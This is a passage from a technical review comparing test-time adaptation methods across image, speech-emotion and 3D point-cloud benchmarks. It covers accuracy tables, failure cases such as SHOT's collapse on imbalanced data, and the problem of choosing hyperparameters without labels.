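On Camelyon17, the best gradient-based methods, TAST and SHOT, were at least ten points ahead of every forward-only method. TAST trains a small module on top of the features, using the predictions for neighbouring samples, while SHOT trains the feature extractor. Both can change more than a shared shift or a prompt can. FOA outperforms TENT on ImageNet-C but did worse than no adaptation on Camelyon17.

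SHOT's loss rewards predictions that are individually confident but spread evenly over the classes. That suits data with equal numbers of tumour and normal slides. Toxic comments are a small minority in CivilComments, and SHOT probably collapsed there because its loss pushes predictions towards an even split. It collapsed even though Liu and colleagues had used test labels to choose every method's settings.

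TACT's large gain on CivilComments depends on knowledge of the shift. The source model wrongly associates mentions of certain demographic groups with toxicity. TACT's altered copies add sentences about such groups, which exposes this association. The other methods did not have this information.

The last row of the table shows results for gradient training with TACT's predictions as labels and SHOT's loss added. This raised accuracy by 13.5 points on Camelyon17 and 5.2 on ImageNet-R, but by no more than 0.2 on the other two datasets. SHOT alone performed well on Camelyon17 and ImageNet-R, so its loss probably accounts for most of the gain.

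### Emotion in speech

*Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* compares 11 methods and concludes that those without backpropagation are the most promising. The differences are mostly small, and the best method changes with the task:

- When a model adapted to new speakers, FOA was best, raising accuracy from 67.1% to 67.6% on one dataset and from 72.5% to 73.8% on another. The second test set has only 240 recordings, so the gain there amounts to three recordings.
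- When a model trained on acted emotions met more natural ones, no method gained more than 0.2 points. One gradient-based method lost 5.2.
- When a model trained on one dataset was tested on the other, T3A raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8% in one direction, but only from 50.0% to 50.2% in the other. In the first direction, LAME reduced accuracy to 28.7%.

In that first direction, T3A, FOA and LAME averaged 37.8%, the same as the unadapted model, while the six entropy-minimising methods averaged 34.4%. Avoiding backpropagation therefore did not protect against a bad correction, and a user would have had to know in advance to choose T3A over LAME. The paper attributes entropy minimisation's weakness to the ambiguity of emotional speech.

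### 3D point clouds

A point cloud is a set of positions in space, such as a laser scanner records. A transformer can group the points into patches and treat each patch as a token. Kong, Jung and Jung (2026), in *SATOR*, remove the tokens that differ most from related ones, since these may come from noise. If $\rho$ is the share of tokens that remain, their method accepts the new prediction only when

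$$\frac{H_{\text{pruned}}}{\rho}<H_{\text{original}},$$

where $H$ is the prediction entropy. With 80% of the tokens left and an original entropy of 1.0, the new entropy must be below 0.8. This guards against predictions that look confident only because most of the evidence is gone.

The table gives average accuracy over 15 corruptions. LN-TTA recalibrates the layer-normalisation parameters without gradients.

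| Method | Backward pass | ModelNet40-C | ScanObjectNN-C | ShapeNet-C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | No | 54.2% | 37.0% | 61.4% |
| T3A | No | 57.2% | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| LAME | No | 54.8% | 36.9% | 59.5% |
| TENT | Yes | 63.5% | 43.5% | 55.0% |
| SAR | Yes | 59.6% | 48.8% | 60.2% |
| SHOT | Yes | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| LN-TTA | No | 69.7% | 48.5% | 64.4% |
| SATOR | No | 70.3% | 49.4% | 64.9% |

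T3A and TENT both improved accuracy on two datasets but scored more than six points below the unadapted model on ShapeNet-C. Kong and colleagues list T3A among the backpropagation methods, although it needs no gradients. Much of T3A's loss came where the source model was already accurate. When the corruption only thinned out the points, T3A lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 70.4%. ShapeNet's classes also differ greatly in number of examples, which is a known problem for prototypes and for losses that favour an even split of predictions across classes.

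The two methods designed for point clouds did better on average than the general ones, which suggests that matching the correction to the data matters more than the choice of family. Speed again varied widely among methods without backpropagation. On ScanObjectNN-C, LN-TTA processed 790 samples per second, SATOR 483, and BFTT3D, which uses source prototypes, 56. BFTT3D also needed 8.8 GB of memory, compared with 1.4 GB for the other two.

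### Choosing settings without labels

Many of these results depend on settings that a user could not have chosen the same way. Liu and colleagues used test labels to pick TACT's settings from 128 combinations. They tuned the competing methods the same way, which makes the comparison more even, but the results show what each method could achieve rather than what a user should expect. The speech study also chose settings by grid search, and a deployed system has no labelled test data for scoring the grid.

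Published defaults avoid this problem only if they suit the new data. Murphy and colleagues kept the original settings for competing methods but adjusted them slightly when the defaults caused severe forgetting. The basic version of NEO has nothing to tune, but the version for changing conditions needs an averaging rate. Niu and colleagues kept three prompt vectors in FOA, even though five or seven worked slightly better, because test data for tuning are usually unavailable. But they halved the weight of the statistics mismatch for ImageNet-R.

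Some settings can be chosen without labels. Chen and colleagues set the weight of EVA-0's feature matching so that its gradients were about as large as those of the entropy term, which gave 500 for ViT-Base and 50 for ResNet-50. Accuracy on ViT-Base stayed above 66% when they multiplied the weight by factors from 0.4 to 2, so the weight does not need to be exact. The rule does not set the layers to update or the averaging rate for the test statistics, which also differed between the two networks.
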